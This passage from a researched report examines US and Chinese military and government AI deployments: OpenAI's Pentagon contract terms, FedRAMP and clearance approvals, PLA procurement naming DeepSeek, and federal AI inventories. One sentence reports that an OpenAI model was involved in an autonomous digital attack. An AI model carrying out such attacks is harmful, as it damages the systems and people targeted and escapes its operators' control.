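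The contract papers partly confirm the role of OpenAI's staff. The Intercept found that the amended contract of 27 February provides for company engineers to work with the military, including at combatant commands. Their stated job is to help government employees install and use the system. This differs from watching for violations, which OpenAI's announcement suggests its cleared safety researchers would help to do.

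The same amendment has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The section might show what OpenAI is allowed to monitor and what happens when it finds a problem. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks. The absence therefore doesn't show that OpenAI obtained better terms than Google or xAI.

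A fair comparison with Anthropic would need the full text of both companies' contracts. Suppose one contract bans a use outright but lets the Pentagon decide what the ban means, while the other has a weaker ban but lets the company suspend service during a dispute. The first would look stricter in an excerpt but might protect less in practice. Definitions, exceptions and rules about which clause prevails in a conflict can all change the result, and a company can leave them out of the excerpt it publishes.

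It isn't clear which of Anthropic's contracts to compare. Claude reached classified networks through contractors such as Palantir, so the relevant limits may be in private agreements between companies. When OpenAI explained its claim further down the page, it qualified the comparison with "based on what we know". The claim may be true, but OpenAI has shown only that it has several kinds of safeguard, not that together they are stricter than Anthropic's.

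In *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, The Intercept complained that the public was being asked to trust the red lines without proof. OpenAI answers that it can terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms, and that it doesn't expect this to happen. Termination is a serious threat only if OpenAI can detect a breach, which is again a question about the redacted section.

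### "Any lawful use" for everyone else

The Pentagon wanted all its suppliers to accept a single standard. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the phrase "all lawful uses" in talks about ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Its press release in May used "lawful operational use". When OpenAI announced its prototype award in June 2025, the company said that every use must follow its own usage policies (Breaking Defense, 2025). Under the new standard, the law sets the default limits, and a company that wants stricter ones has to negotiate them.

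People briefed on the talks told the New York Times that at least some companies had received safeguards "akin to what Anthropic sought" on drones and surveillance. Kyodo News reported in late April that Google's agreement for classified work excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and that the detailed terms were not public. The Altoona Mirror (2026) reported that one company, which it did not identify, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

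If these reports are right, "any lawful use" describes the agreements less completely than the Pentagon's announcement implied, and it is harder to explain why the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree. According to an anonymous source familiar with those talks, quoted by Bloomberg Government, the Pentagon offered Anthropic some of its own language, but the company thought the Pentagon could still set the limits aside when it saw a need. The Pentagon's position was that it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose and that a contractual guarantee might not be necessary. The texts of the agreements remain secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the other companies received firmer wording than Anthropic was offered.

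The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) gave members of Congress background on the dispute in May, including how Anthropic's exclusion might affect innovation and competition. The Intercept's lawsuit made the contract papers public.

### The disputed "minimal refusal rates" clause

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon signed a separate document, dated 6 February, agreeing to an expanded P00003. OpenAI replied that the version containing the phrase was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it.

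The government changed its account within a day. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then suggested there had been "wires crossing" in the release of the documents.

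The documents firmly support the claim in Biddle's headline that the Pentagon asked for such a model, and OpenAI's account agrees. They don't settle whether OpenAI accepted. The lawyer's first answer favours The Intercept's reading, but agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the signed contract could disprove it.

The signatures came three weeks before the classified agreement and three days before the announcement that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, so P00003 may have concerned the unclassified service. The phrase also would not necessarily have meant removing safeguards. Military users have legitimate reasons to ask about explosives or enemy tactics, and a model that refuses such questions is of little use to them. But "minimal" does not limit which refusals should be removed, and OpenAI had promised not to remove key safeguards for national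 security customers. The Pentagon could resolve the dispute by releasing the signed version of that page.

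## Claims about security authorization and clearance

When the Pentagon signed up eight companies for classified work in May 2026, it did not answer a reporter who asked whether it had authorized all of them. The question is hard to answer because "cleared", "accredited" and "authorized" refer to approvals that different officials give to different things. Sellers often confuse these terms. *Anthropic Solutions for the Public Sector*, a web page from the reseller Carahsoft, lists FedRAMP High and impact level 5 under the heading "Security Clearances". Both are approvals of a cloud service, whereas a clearance belongs to a person or a company.

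### Four approvals

| Approval | Who grants it | What they examine | What it doesn't show | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal clearance | A government agency; DOE grants its own | One person's background, such as debts, foreign contacts and criminal record | Anything about the employer's product | None |
| Facility clearance | The Pentagon's security agency, DOE or a few others | A company's ownership, foreign ties, senior managers and security procedures | Whether the company's software is secure or in use | None |
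| FedRAMP status or impact level | FedRAMP, usually with a sponsoring agency; the Pentagon for impact levels | The security controls of a cloud service | Whether a model's answers are accurate or safe | FedRAMP Marketplace; nothing as open for impact levels |
| Authorization to operate | A senior official at the agency that will run the system | One system in one setting, and the risks that remain | Whether anyone uses the system, or whether another agency would accept it | None, though the Marketplace counts some of the letters |

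A personal clearance lets someone see classified information when their job requires it. Anthropic told the court in March 2026 that the government had consistently given its staff the clearances they needed for classified work, and that these "remain in place today". The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk a few days earlier, and the government was removing its product while its employees kept their clearances.

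A company can apply for a facility clearance only if an agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for a particular contract. Employees normally get their clearances through a cleared employer, so OpenAI, which mentions researchers with security clearances, probably has a facility clearance too. Neither type of clearance covers the room that houses the computers. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, describes a plan to put CoreWeave's AI cloud in rooms specially accredited for classified intelligence. Leidos, an established contractor, will handle the accreditation.

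FedRAMP grades a cloud service as Low, Moderate or High by how much harm a breach could do. Its register now lists these as Classes B, C and D. All three cover only unclassified data. The Pentagon's impact levels also cover classified data. Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 is for data classified Secret.

FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reports that a service must meet more than 400 security controls and pass an outside assessment to reach FedRAMP High. The controls cover matters such as who can log in, how the service encrypts data and how fast the company fixes flaws. A chatbot could meet all of them and still make up the answer to a simple question. FedRAMP's (2025) criteria for prioritizing AI chatbots also cover sign-on, user roles, data separation and demand from agencies, but not accuracy.

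Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that authorizing Grok would "undermine public trust" in how the government adopts AI, partly because Grok gives biased answers. FedRAMP was never meant to test for bias, so her objection is less to its review than to how people will interpret the result. An incident at OpenAI also shows the gap between what the review covers and what people may take authorization to mean. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the company added its GPT-5.6 models to its authorized service weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous digital attack.

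FedRAMP status is also weaker evidence of security than it appears. ProPublica reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) that FedRAMP authorized a large Microsoft cloud product even though the company could not fully explain how it protected sensitive data and the government's own reviewers had been unable to vouch for the product. FedRAMP relies on outside assessors, and the companies under assessment pay them, as Dudley (2026) points out in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*. A given assessment may still be right, but the assessors are independent only in the sense that they are separate firms.

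An agency still has to authorize a FedRAMP service for its own use, and it can refuse. On 4 September 2026, FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* quoted Emil Michael saying the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk. Five days later, FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reported that the company had added a newer model to its FedRAMP High platform for agencies.

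### How a model borrows an authorization

FedRAMP authorizes a service within a boundary, a defined set of computers, software and procedures. A model maker can avoid years of work by running its product inside someone else's boundary. Palantir sells this service as FedStart. According to its AWS Marketplace description, customers inherit the security controls of Palantir's approved platform and can cut the wait for an authorization to operate "from years to months or even weeks".

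Suppose a service needs 400 security controls. The data centre's owner already meets those for locked doors, guards and backup power, and Palantir already meets many of those for user accounts, logs and software updates. If the two together cover 320, the model maker has to prove only the remaining 80, which concern its own application. An assessor still has to check those 80, so an authorization obtained this way is real, but most of the security that the assessors tested belongs to other companies.

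Amazon's May 2025 announcement shows how wording can attribute a host's authorization to the model it hosts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) describes Anthropic's and Meta's models as approved. FedScoop more accurately reported that Amazon had received authorizations that allowed agencies to use the models. The approval covered only certain versions. The two Claude models on the list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, were each about a year old, so an agency that needed an approved service could not assume it would get Anthropic's latest model.

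Anthropic (2025) used similar language about Google the month before, announcing that Claude models were "now authorized for FedRAMP High" work through Google's Vertex AI. This suggests that Google takes more responsibility than it does. According to Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, Google keeps its own infrastructure authorized but "doesn't validate the compliance status" of other companies' models that customers deploy there. The agency using those models has to check their compliance itself.

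The host also determines which data a user may enter. Anthropic's advice on this was inconsistent in 2026. One version of its public-sector FAQ listed both Amazon's and Google's services as suitable for export-controlled defence data, while another listed only Amazon's. A contractor who followed the wrong version could have broken export law while using an authorized cloud.

Sometimes a single tool depends on three companies. The Department of Veterans Affairs' security tool came from Andesite, ran on Amazon's Bedrock and used Anthropic's Claude. In May 2026 the FedRAMP Marketplace had entries for Andesite and for Amazon's government cloud, so a search for Anthropic would not have turned up the authorization behind the tool. FedRAMP has since redesigned the Marketplace, and each product's page now lists the outside services it depends on, which should make these dependencies easier to trace.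 But FedRAMP also stopped showing which agencies had authorized a product, which was one of the best clues to who might be using it.

### Checking Anthropic's claim

Two accounts of Anthropic's FedRAMP status from March 2026 conflict, and one appears to be wrong. In its complaint that month, Anthropic wrote that it had put substantial resources into "pursuing—and obtaining—authorization" in FedRAMP, but it didn't name the product, the authorization level or the holder. FedScoop reported that Anthropic was still working toward being "independently FedRAMP certified" and meanwhile reached agencies through Palantir, Amazon and Google.

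Anthropic could only have meant Claude for Government, a separate version that it describes as authorized at FedRAMP High, or the Claude services that Amazon and Google run. It cannot have meant the Claude models themselves, because FedRAMP doesn't authorize models. Anthropic explains in its FAQ that "AI models are software components, not cloud services." Claude Enterprise, the commercial product Anthropic announced for Livermore, is also ruled out because it has no FedRAMP authorization.

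According to Anthropic's help page *Get started with Claude for Government*, the authorization "is held through" Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services, and a firm called Schellman did the assessment. FedRAMP's official listing, *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*, agrees with the help page about the service. It names Palantir Technologies as the vendor, gives the level as High and counts six authorizations. The May 2026 version of the FedRAMP Marketplace had entries for OpenAI, Google and xAI but apparently none for Anthropic.

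Claude for Government probably entered Palantir's FedRAMP boundary between April and August 2025. The register gives 19 November 2024, but that is the date FedRAMP certified Palantir's service, and Palantir didn't announce that Anthropic was joining FedStart until April 2025. In August, GSA (2025) wrote that Claude for Government "supports FedRAMP High workloads". Judge Lin's statement that two agencies granted Claude FedRAMP High authorization in June fits this period, although she may have been referring to a different Claude service. The six authorizations on Palantir's listing don't narrow the period, because agencies may have issued them for other Palantir products.

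| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which product? | Claude for Government | Anthropic |
| At what level? | High, for unclassified data | Anthropic, FedRAMP |
| Who holds the authorization? | Palantir | Anthropic, FedRAMP |
| Since when? | November 2024 for Palantir's service; probably mid-2025 for Claude | FedRAMP, GSA |

Anthropic's sentence is accurate if "obtaining" covers an authorization that Palantir holds, and FedScoop was right that Anthropic did not yet have its own. Most readers of the complaint would have assumed that it did. Claude for Government could lose its authorization if Palantir ended the arrangement or lost its certification, even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong. Anthropic cited the authorization in the complaint to show how far the government had come to trust it, but approval of Palantir's platform is weaker evidence of that trust than approval of Anthropic's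 own platform would be.

Anthropic chose its words better in July 2026, when *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* described the new tools as "delivered through a FedRAMP High authorized environment". The model runs in that environment, while the user's conversation history stays on the agency's own device, which the agency has to secure. Anthropic also offers documents to support "the agency ATO process", in which each agency grants its own authorization to operate.

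An outsider can verify this much in an afternoon, but can't go further because the security file isn't public. Agencies can request the file, which includes the assessor's findings and the list of unfixed weaknesses.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI in autumn 2026

| Company and product | FedRAMP status | Date in the register | Authorizations counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Certified at Moderate | 9 January 2026 | 1 |
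| Google: Gemini for Government, own listing | Certified at Low | 21 January 2026 | 2 |
| Google: the same product, as part of Google Cloud | Certified at High | 4 December 2019 | 27 for all of Google Cloud (May 2026) |
| xAI: Grok for Government | Seeking High, not certified | In process since 10 April 2026 | 0 |

OpenAI has its own authorization through FedRAMP 20x, a faster route that relies more on automated evidence. OpenAI (2026) announced Moderate status on 27 April, more than three months after the January certification date in FedRAMP's listing. That date probably belongs to an earlier approval at the Low level, which the company had planned to complete by early November 2025. If so, a reader who combined the January date with the Moderate level would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had held Moderate status since January.

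OpenAI went through a pilot version of FedRAMP 20x. Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to complete the full process at the equivalent of FedRAMP Moderate, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. OpenAI's authorization applies to a separate edition of ChatGPT with fewer features and does not cover an employee's use of the ordinary ChatGPT website. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that software must send its requests to a dedicated government address to comply.

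OpenAI's models have reached higher authorization levels through other companies' authorizations than through OpenAI's own product. By July 2025, Microsoft's version had approval for the highest classification level, while OpenAI itself had no FedRAMP status.

**Google's** position is the easiest to misjudge because Gemini for Government has two FedRAMP authorizations. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* shows that the product has its own authorization at Low and another at High as part of the Google Cloud package. In December 2025, Google Cloud (2025) promoted the product with a reference to its "FedRAMP High and DoW Impact Level 5 (IL5) authorized commercial cloud". Someone who checks this claim only against FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing, which gives the level as Low, may wrongly conclude that Google exaggerated by two levels. FedRAMP certified the Google Cloud package in 2019,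 four years before Google released the first Gemini model, so the certification date doesn't show when Gemini became part of the package.

xAI had no FedRAMP authorization in September 2025, when GSA offered Grok to every agency for 42 cents over 18 months, with an "upgrade path" to FedRAMP (GSA, 2025). The Department of Agriculture later agreed to sponsor xAI's application for FedRAMP High authorization. By April 2026, according to FedScoop, a DOE laboratory was piloting Grok and three other agencies were using it to varying degrees. In November, a FedRAMP listing that appears to be xAI's still showed the application in process.

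The agencies may not have broken any rules, because an official can accept the risk of a service for limited use before FedRAMP finishes reviewing it. The Pentagon also approved Grok for sensitive unclassified data on GenAI.mil in August, after running its own tests. A product's lack of FedRAMP authorization is therefore poor evidence that the government isn't using it.

### NNSA's cloud for nuclear weapons data

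None of the approvals in the table above would let a service hold nuclear weapons designs, and Impact Level 6 would not either. The designs are Restricted Data, so DOE and NNSA decide whether a service may hold them.

On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud built with Amazon Web Services, calling it the first to receive "enterprise authorization" to process Secret Restricted Data. "Enterprise" presumably means that one decision covers all of NNSA's laboratories, plants and sites, where previously each would have needed its own. The claim to be first is limited to this kind of authorization. NNSA had already tested Claude on Top Secret Amazon servers in 2024, and Venado, a supercomputer rather than a cloud, was running OpenAI's models on a classified network in 2025.

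The announcement is good evidence of an authorization, since NNSA is the customer and the body responsible for the data. It is also fairly good evidence that the cloud is operating, because NNSA wrote that it "is enabling" design and production sites to use shared tools. NNSA used the future tense for AI, writing that the cloud "will house" its first work for the Genesis Mission and "will also support" the mission's wider efforts.

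NNSA did not name an AI model or an AI company. The case that the "Genesis Mission workloads" include Claude is weak. Anthropic says that Claude is available in Amazon's region for Secret data, and Amazon is also NNSA's partner. But that region and NNSA's cloud are different environments with different authorizations, and NNSA had issued stop-work orders to Anthropic that spring. The case for ChatGPT is equally weak, since it relies on OpenAI's reported agreement with Amazon for classified work. The workloads might also be surrogate models for physics simulations, with no language model among them.

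No commercial model is confirmed to be on this cloud. Confirming one would require NNSA to name it or a laboratory to publish something routine, such as user instructions.

### Penalties for false security claims

The main law for penalizing companies that lie to the government about security is the False Claims Act. It lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Employees who report their employer can receive a share of the money recovered.

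MorseCorp, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million and admitted that it had let an outside company host its email without making sure that the host met security standards equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. It had also given itself a security score of 104 out of 110. A consultant later put the true score at −142, and MorseCorp took almost a year to correct the score it had given itself. In May 2025, Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million over an internal system that allegedly lacked required protections. The settlement did not establish that Raytheon was liable.

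In at least one criminal case, announced in December 2025, the Justice Department charged a former senior manager at a government contractor with fraud and obstruction. Prosecutors allege that she falsely told agencies a cloud platform met the controls for FedRAMP High and for impact levels 4 and 5, and that she hid its weaknesses from the outside assessors. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, the assessors' visits did not uncover the problem at the time.

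None of these defendants makes frontier models, but the cases show which statements are legally risky. They concern what contractors told the government in contracts, scores and audits, which officials relied on when they paid. An imprecise sentence in a press release, such as one that calls a model "authorized" when its host holds the authorization, is much less likely to lead to a case. The threat of prosecution therefore makes a company's formal submissions more credible than its marketing, which is mostly what the public sees.

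### Advertising a facility clearance

Companies may advertise their FedRAMP status, and all of the large AI companies that have it do so. But the federal rules for contractors that handle classified information, known as the NISPOM, forbid a company to use its facility clearance for advertising or promotion. The company may still advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, which is how many outsiders learn that it does classified work.

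The ban explains why announcements of classified deals mention cleared engineers or an authorized cloud but hardly ever the company's own clearance. It also means that a company's silence about its clearance doesn't show whether it has one. Reflection, the least known of the model makers in the Pentagon's May agreements, may have had a facility clearance for years or may still have been waiting for one, and under the rules its publicity should look the same either way.

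## Chinese military use of DeepSeek in procurement records

In most of the American cases, a company or an agency announced a deployment and outsiders tried to check it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has not announced any work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the PLA publishes little about which models it runs. Outsiders therefore rely on procurement notices from PLA units and on patents and papers by military researchers. These documents make it very likely that parts of the PLA have tried DeepSeek's models, but they do not show that the PLA has used one in a military operation.

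### How many documents name DeepSeek

The PLA runs an online portal where its units post tenders, or invitations to bid for contracts. Researchers collect these notices and search them for the names of AI models. Haver (2025) did this for the security company Recorded Future in *Artificial Eyes*. Cheung and Lau (2025) did it for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. The news agency Reuters published its own review in October 2025, and The Jerusalem Post reprinted it in full.

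Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has the largest collection of these records. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses part of it to study command and intelligence systems. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) gives early examples from a separate CSET study of language models.

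| Study | Procurement documents | Period | Finding on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haver | PLA and defence industry records | To late May 2025 | Over 150 references, some to the same document |
| Reuters | Tenders from PLA entities | 2025 | A dozen tenders, against one for Alibaba's Qwen |
| Cheung and Lau | Several hundred PLA tenders | Six months of 2025 | "Dozens" of documents |
| Probasco and colleagues | Thousands of PLA requests | 2023 and 2024 | None on R1, which came out later |
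| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related PLA documents | Three years to April 2026 | Several examples, no total |

These counts can't be added together, because the studies count different things and probably found many of the same notices. If each document appeared two or three times among Haver's 150 references, she found between 50 and 75 documents. Reuters is only partly independent of Jamestown, which gave the agency its report before publication. The reporters found a dozen tenders themselves but could not verify all of Jamestown's.

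Reuters and Haver both found DeepSeek named more often than Qwen. Haver also found many more references to DeepSeek than to ChatGLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

The share of notices that name DeepSeek is a poor measure of how much the PLA uses the model. According to Cheung and Lau, the portal posts around 25,000 notices a day, which would be about 4.5 million in six months. If "dozens" means 60, only one notice in 75,000 named DeepSeek. But most of those notices presumably have nothing to do with AI, and secret purchases are unlikely to appear on a public portal.

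### Following one tender

In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province published a notice for a cyber range, a closed set of computers where staff practise attack and defence. McFaul and Bresnick quote the notice's requirement that the range "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models". The unit asked for functions including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick reasonably conclude that the PLA is exploring Chinese models for cyber operations.

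Later in the article, McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". For that to be true of the cyber range, a company had to win the contract, it had to deliver a working system, the system had to run DeepSeek and not one of the "other large models", and staff had to use it. If each step had an 80% chance, the chance of all four would be about 41%. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents do not support "comprehensive claims" about what the PLA has adopted.

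The same two phrases appear in a November 2026 report by two US House committees. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) says the report cites a cyber range notice dated 10 July. The unit may have advertised the project again, another unit may have copied the wording, or one of the dates may be wrong. Someone who combined the two sources could easily count one cyber range as two. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

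In a letter about Nvidia's chip exports, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, made the much stronger claim that DeepSeek is "now integrated into" PLA systems. The cyber range notice shows only that one unit wanted such a system.

An award is better evidence than a tender. Haver followed a November 2024 tender for an AI system for early warning of infectious diseases. Results published that December ranked Zhongke Wenge, a company, first, so she concluded that the buyer, probably part of the PLA, appears to have bought the system. This roughly matches the "agreed" stage in the American cases. The results don't show that the company delivered anything, and the tender did not name DeepSeek.

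Awards can also be for hardware rather than a model. Cheung and Lau report that Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company, won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, but they describe its defence contracts as being for AI hardware. Prokerala reports that the military sought servers in January 2026 that could support both DeepSeek and Qwen. A unit that buys such a server may use it to run DeepSeek, Qwen, both or neither.

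### Patents and papers

A patent describes a design, which the applicant may never have built. One application by a PLA research institute, which Haver summarizes, refers to Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which Google DeepMind never released to the public, so the applicants had almost certainly only read about them. Likewise, a patent that names DeepSeek may not show that the applicant has used it. Beihang University filed one for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide what to do about small, slow targets, and Reuters cautioned that patents don't necessarily describe working technology.

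Research papers are better evidence than procurement records that somebody tried a model, but their numbers need checking. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The human figure is odd because it implies that planners would finish a scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break. The system's reported time works out to about five milliseconds per scenario. A reasoning model usually takes seconds or minutes to write an answer, so ordinary simulation software may have assessed most of the scenarios.

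Military authors disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, praise its efficiency and recommend it for electronic warfare. Others, according to Cheung and Lau, complain that it responds at uneven speeds, gives results that are hard to reproduce on a poor network, and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The complaints are better evidence of real trials than the praise is, because researchers would normally have to run a model to find such faults.

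But not all the critics seem to know the models well. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at an army academy consider R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and prefer the "more compact" V3. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and the two are the same size. Either the experts had not worked closely with the models, or someone introduced the mistake when summarizing their paper.

A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. This is the clearest statement of actual use, but he works for a state-owned aircraft maker and was talking about aeronautical research. The South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that the PLA itself had begun using DeepSeek in non-combat roles, according to FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). Later tenders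 are consistent with this, including a July notice in the House report that specifies DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.

### Fashionable names, missing notices and translation

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese companies had a commercial reason to mention DeepSeek. That February, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour and was supposedly "powered by" DeepSeek. R1 had been out for only a few weeks, so Norinco must have designed most of the vehicle without it. A language model is also a poor choice for steering at that speed. DeepSeek may have handled spoken commands or route planning, or Norinco may have added it mainly for publicity at the launch.

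Haver concludes that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work. This conclusion relies on the contractor TRS's own claim that it supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model, though Haver warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate.

A tender that includes the phrase "DeepSeek and other large models" doesn't show why the buyer chose those words. The officer who wrote it may have tested several models and chosen the best, or may simply want the project to look modern.

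Missing documents can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate the PLA's use of DeepSeek. If the PLA takes a notice offline, other researchers can check it only if someone saved a copy. Recorded Future does not publish its source documents, so readers cannot look for duplicates among the 150 references or see whether a later notice cancelled a purchase. Publishing the documents might lead the PLA to post fewer notices, but it would let others catch mistakes.

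Translation causes further errors. Chinese documents often use the term "large model", which can refer to systems that don't generate text. Haver counted such a reference only when other details showed that the model was generative, which gives a lower total than counting every reference.

Even a specific model name in a tender can mislead readers about who developed the model. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to do research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model, according to McFaul and Bresnick. DeepSeek made its best-known model of that size by retraining Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on answers from R1. If the laboratory meant that model, a tender counted as Chinese military demand for DeepSeek was largely demand for an American model.

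### Why open-weight models are hard to trace

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers without an account, contract or payment. On a network with no internet connection, the model sends nothing back to DeepSeek. Prokerala describes a military request for comments, issued in May, that asked for this arrangement, with DeepSeek and three other Chinese model families running entirely on an internal network.

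DeepSeek may not know which PLA units have copies of its models. Anthropic had at least supplied Claude to the Pentagon, though it couldn't see how the Pentagon used it. The PLA's use of DeepSeek might also leave no contract or payment for an outsider to find, whereas American databases list at least some of the money the Pentagon commits to AI companies.

American businesses show how much AI use the usual records can miss. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb had paid the developer nothing. Congress learned these details only by asking the company, which it can't do with the PLA.

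The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which wrote the report with the Select Committee, adds that a company can adapt an open-weight model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. A PLA unit could then be using DeepSeek inside a contractor's "military large model" without knowing it. The tenders may therefore understate how widely the PLA uses DeepSeek, even though some tenders that name DeepSeek probably never led to its use.

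### The US allegations and the replies

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said this went "above and beyond open-source access" to its models, according to Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls*. The allegation is about the company's conduct, so evidence that PLA units use its models isn't enough to support it. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for defence work, but that alone doesn't show that those companies willingly support the PLA.

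As evidence, the official said that procurement records of the PLA and China's defence industry mention DeepSeek more than 150 times. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* notes that Reuters could not verify this. Recorded Future had published almost the same figure for the same kinds of records a few days earlier, so the two figures may well have a common origin. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, which would support the allegation if true, but did not name an institution or a service. The government may have secret intelligence that it cannot publish. In October, a State Department spokesperson repeated the accusation in nearly the same words without adding evidence.

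The House report describes a possible link between the Chinese military and Zhipu, not DeepSeek. People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the company and the military, but did not report what the visitors discussed.

Official restrictions are not a reliable guide to the strength of the evidence either. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The delay doesn't mean officials thought the case was weak. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies but left out DeepSeek, which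 lawmakers had asked it to include. Based on the tenders, one would have expected DeepSeek to be listed before Alibaba. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at a Washington think tank, told The Wire China (2026) that the government's justifications were "quite ambiguous".

The Department of Homeland Security went further in July 2026 and ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, though it didn't make the order public until October. *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that the department's stated concerns included DeepSeek's servers in China and the Chinese authorities' potential access to sensitive American data. These are reasons for Americans to avoid DeepSeek's online service, whether or not the PLA uses its models.

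China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies. The commerce ministry called the US ban on DeepSeek discriminatory, according to Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*. The foreign ministry had made the same objection in June, when reporters asked about the Entity List. Both ministries could have made these objections whether or not DeepSeek had helped the military.

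DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry did not respond when Reuters asked in 2025 about military uses of AI. Their silence isn't evidence either way. DeepSeek could say whether it has signed contracts with the PLA or sent engineers to help it. But it could not credibly promise that no PLA unit runs its models, because anyone can download them without telling the company.

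## What must be disclosed, what may not be, and who can check the rest

American agencies publish more about their AI than the PLA does, partly because the law requires it. Most civilian agencies must publish a list of their AI uses each year. But the Pentagon and classified systems are exempt, and other rules bar officials and contractors from discussing some of their work. Only a few bodies with access to secrets, such as congressional committees and government auditors, can check the rest on the public's behalf.

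### The yearly inventories

President Trump created the AI use case inventories by executive order in December 2020. Congress then wrote them into law through the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorization act for 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025). A president who revoked the order would therefore still need Congress to repeal the legal requirement. The White House budget office (OMB) still decides much of what the inventories contain.

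For 2025, OMB required agencies to submit their lists by 22 December and publish them by 28 January 2026. Each entry may have to give the stage of development, the supplier, the start date and whether the system has an authorization to operate. These fields would answer several questions that press releases don't. No field asks for the number of users or the name of the model, though some agencies name the model anyway. NASA listed two chatbots built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop, so an agency "using Claude" in January 2026 could be using a model that Anthropic first released in June 2024.

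OMB tells agencies to include a use when they are unsure whether to. They may withhold an entry from the public where the law allows it, for example if a freedom-of-information exemption covers it, but they must publish whatever parts they can. They may not withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment.

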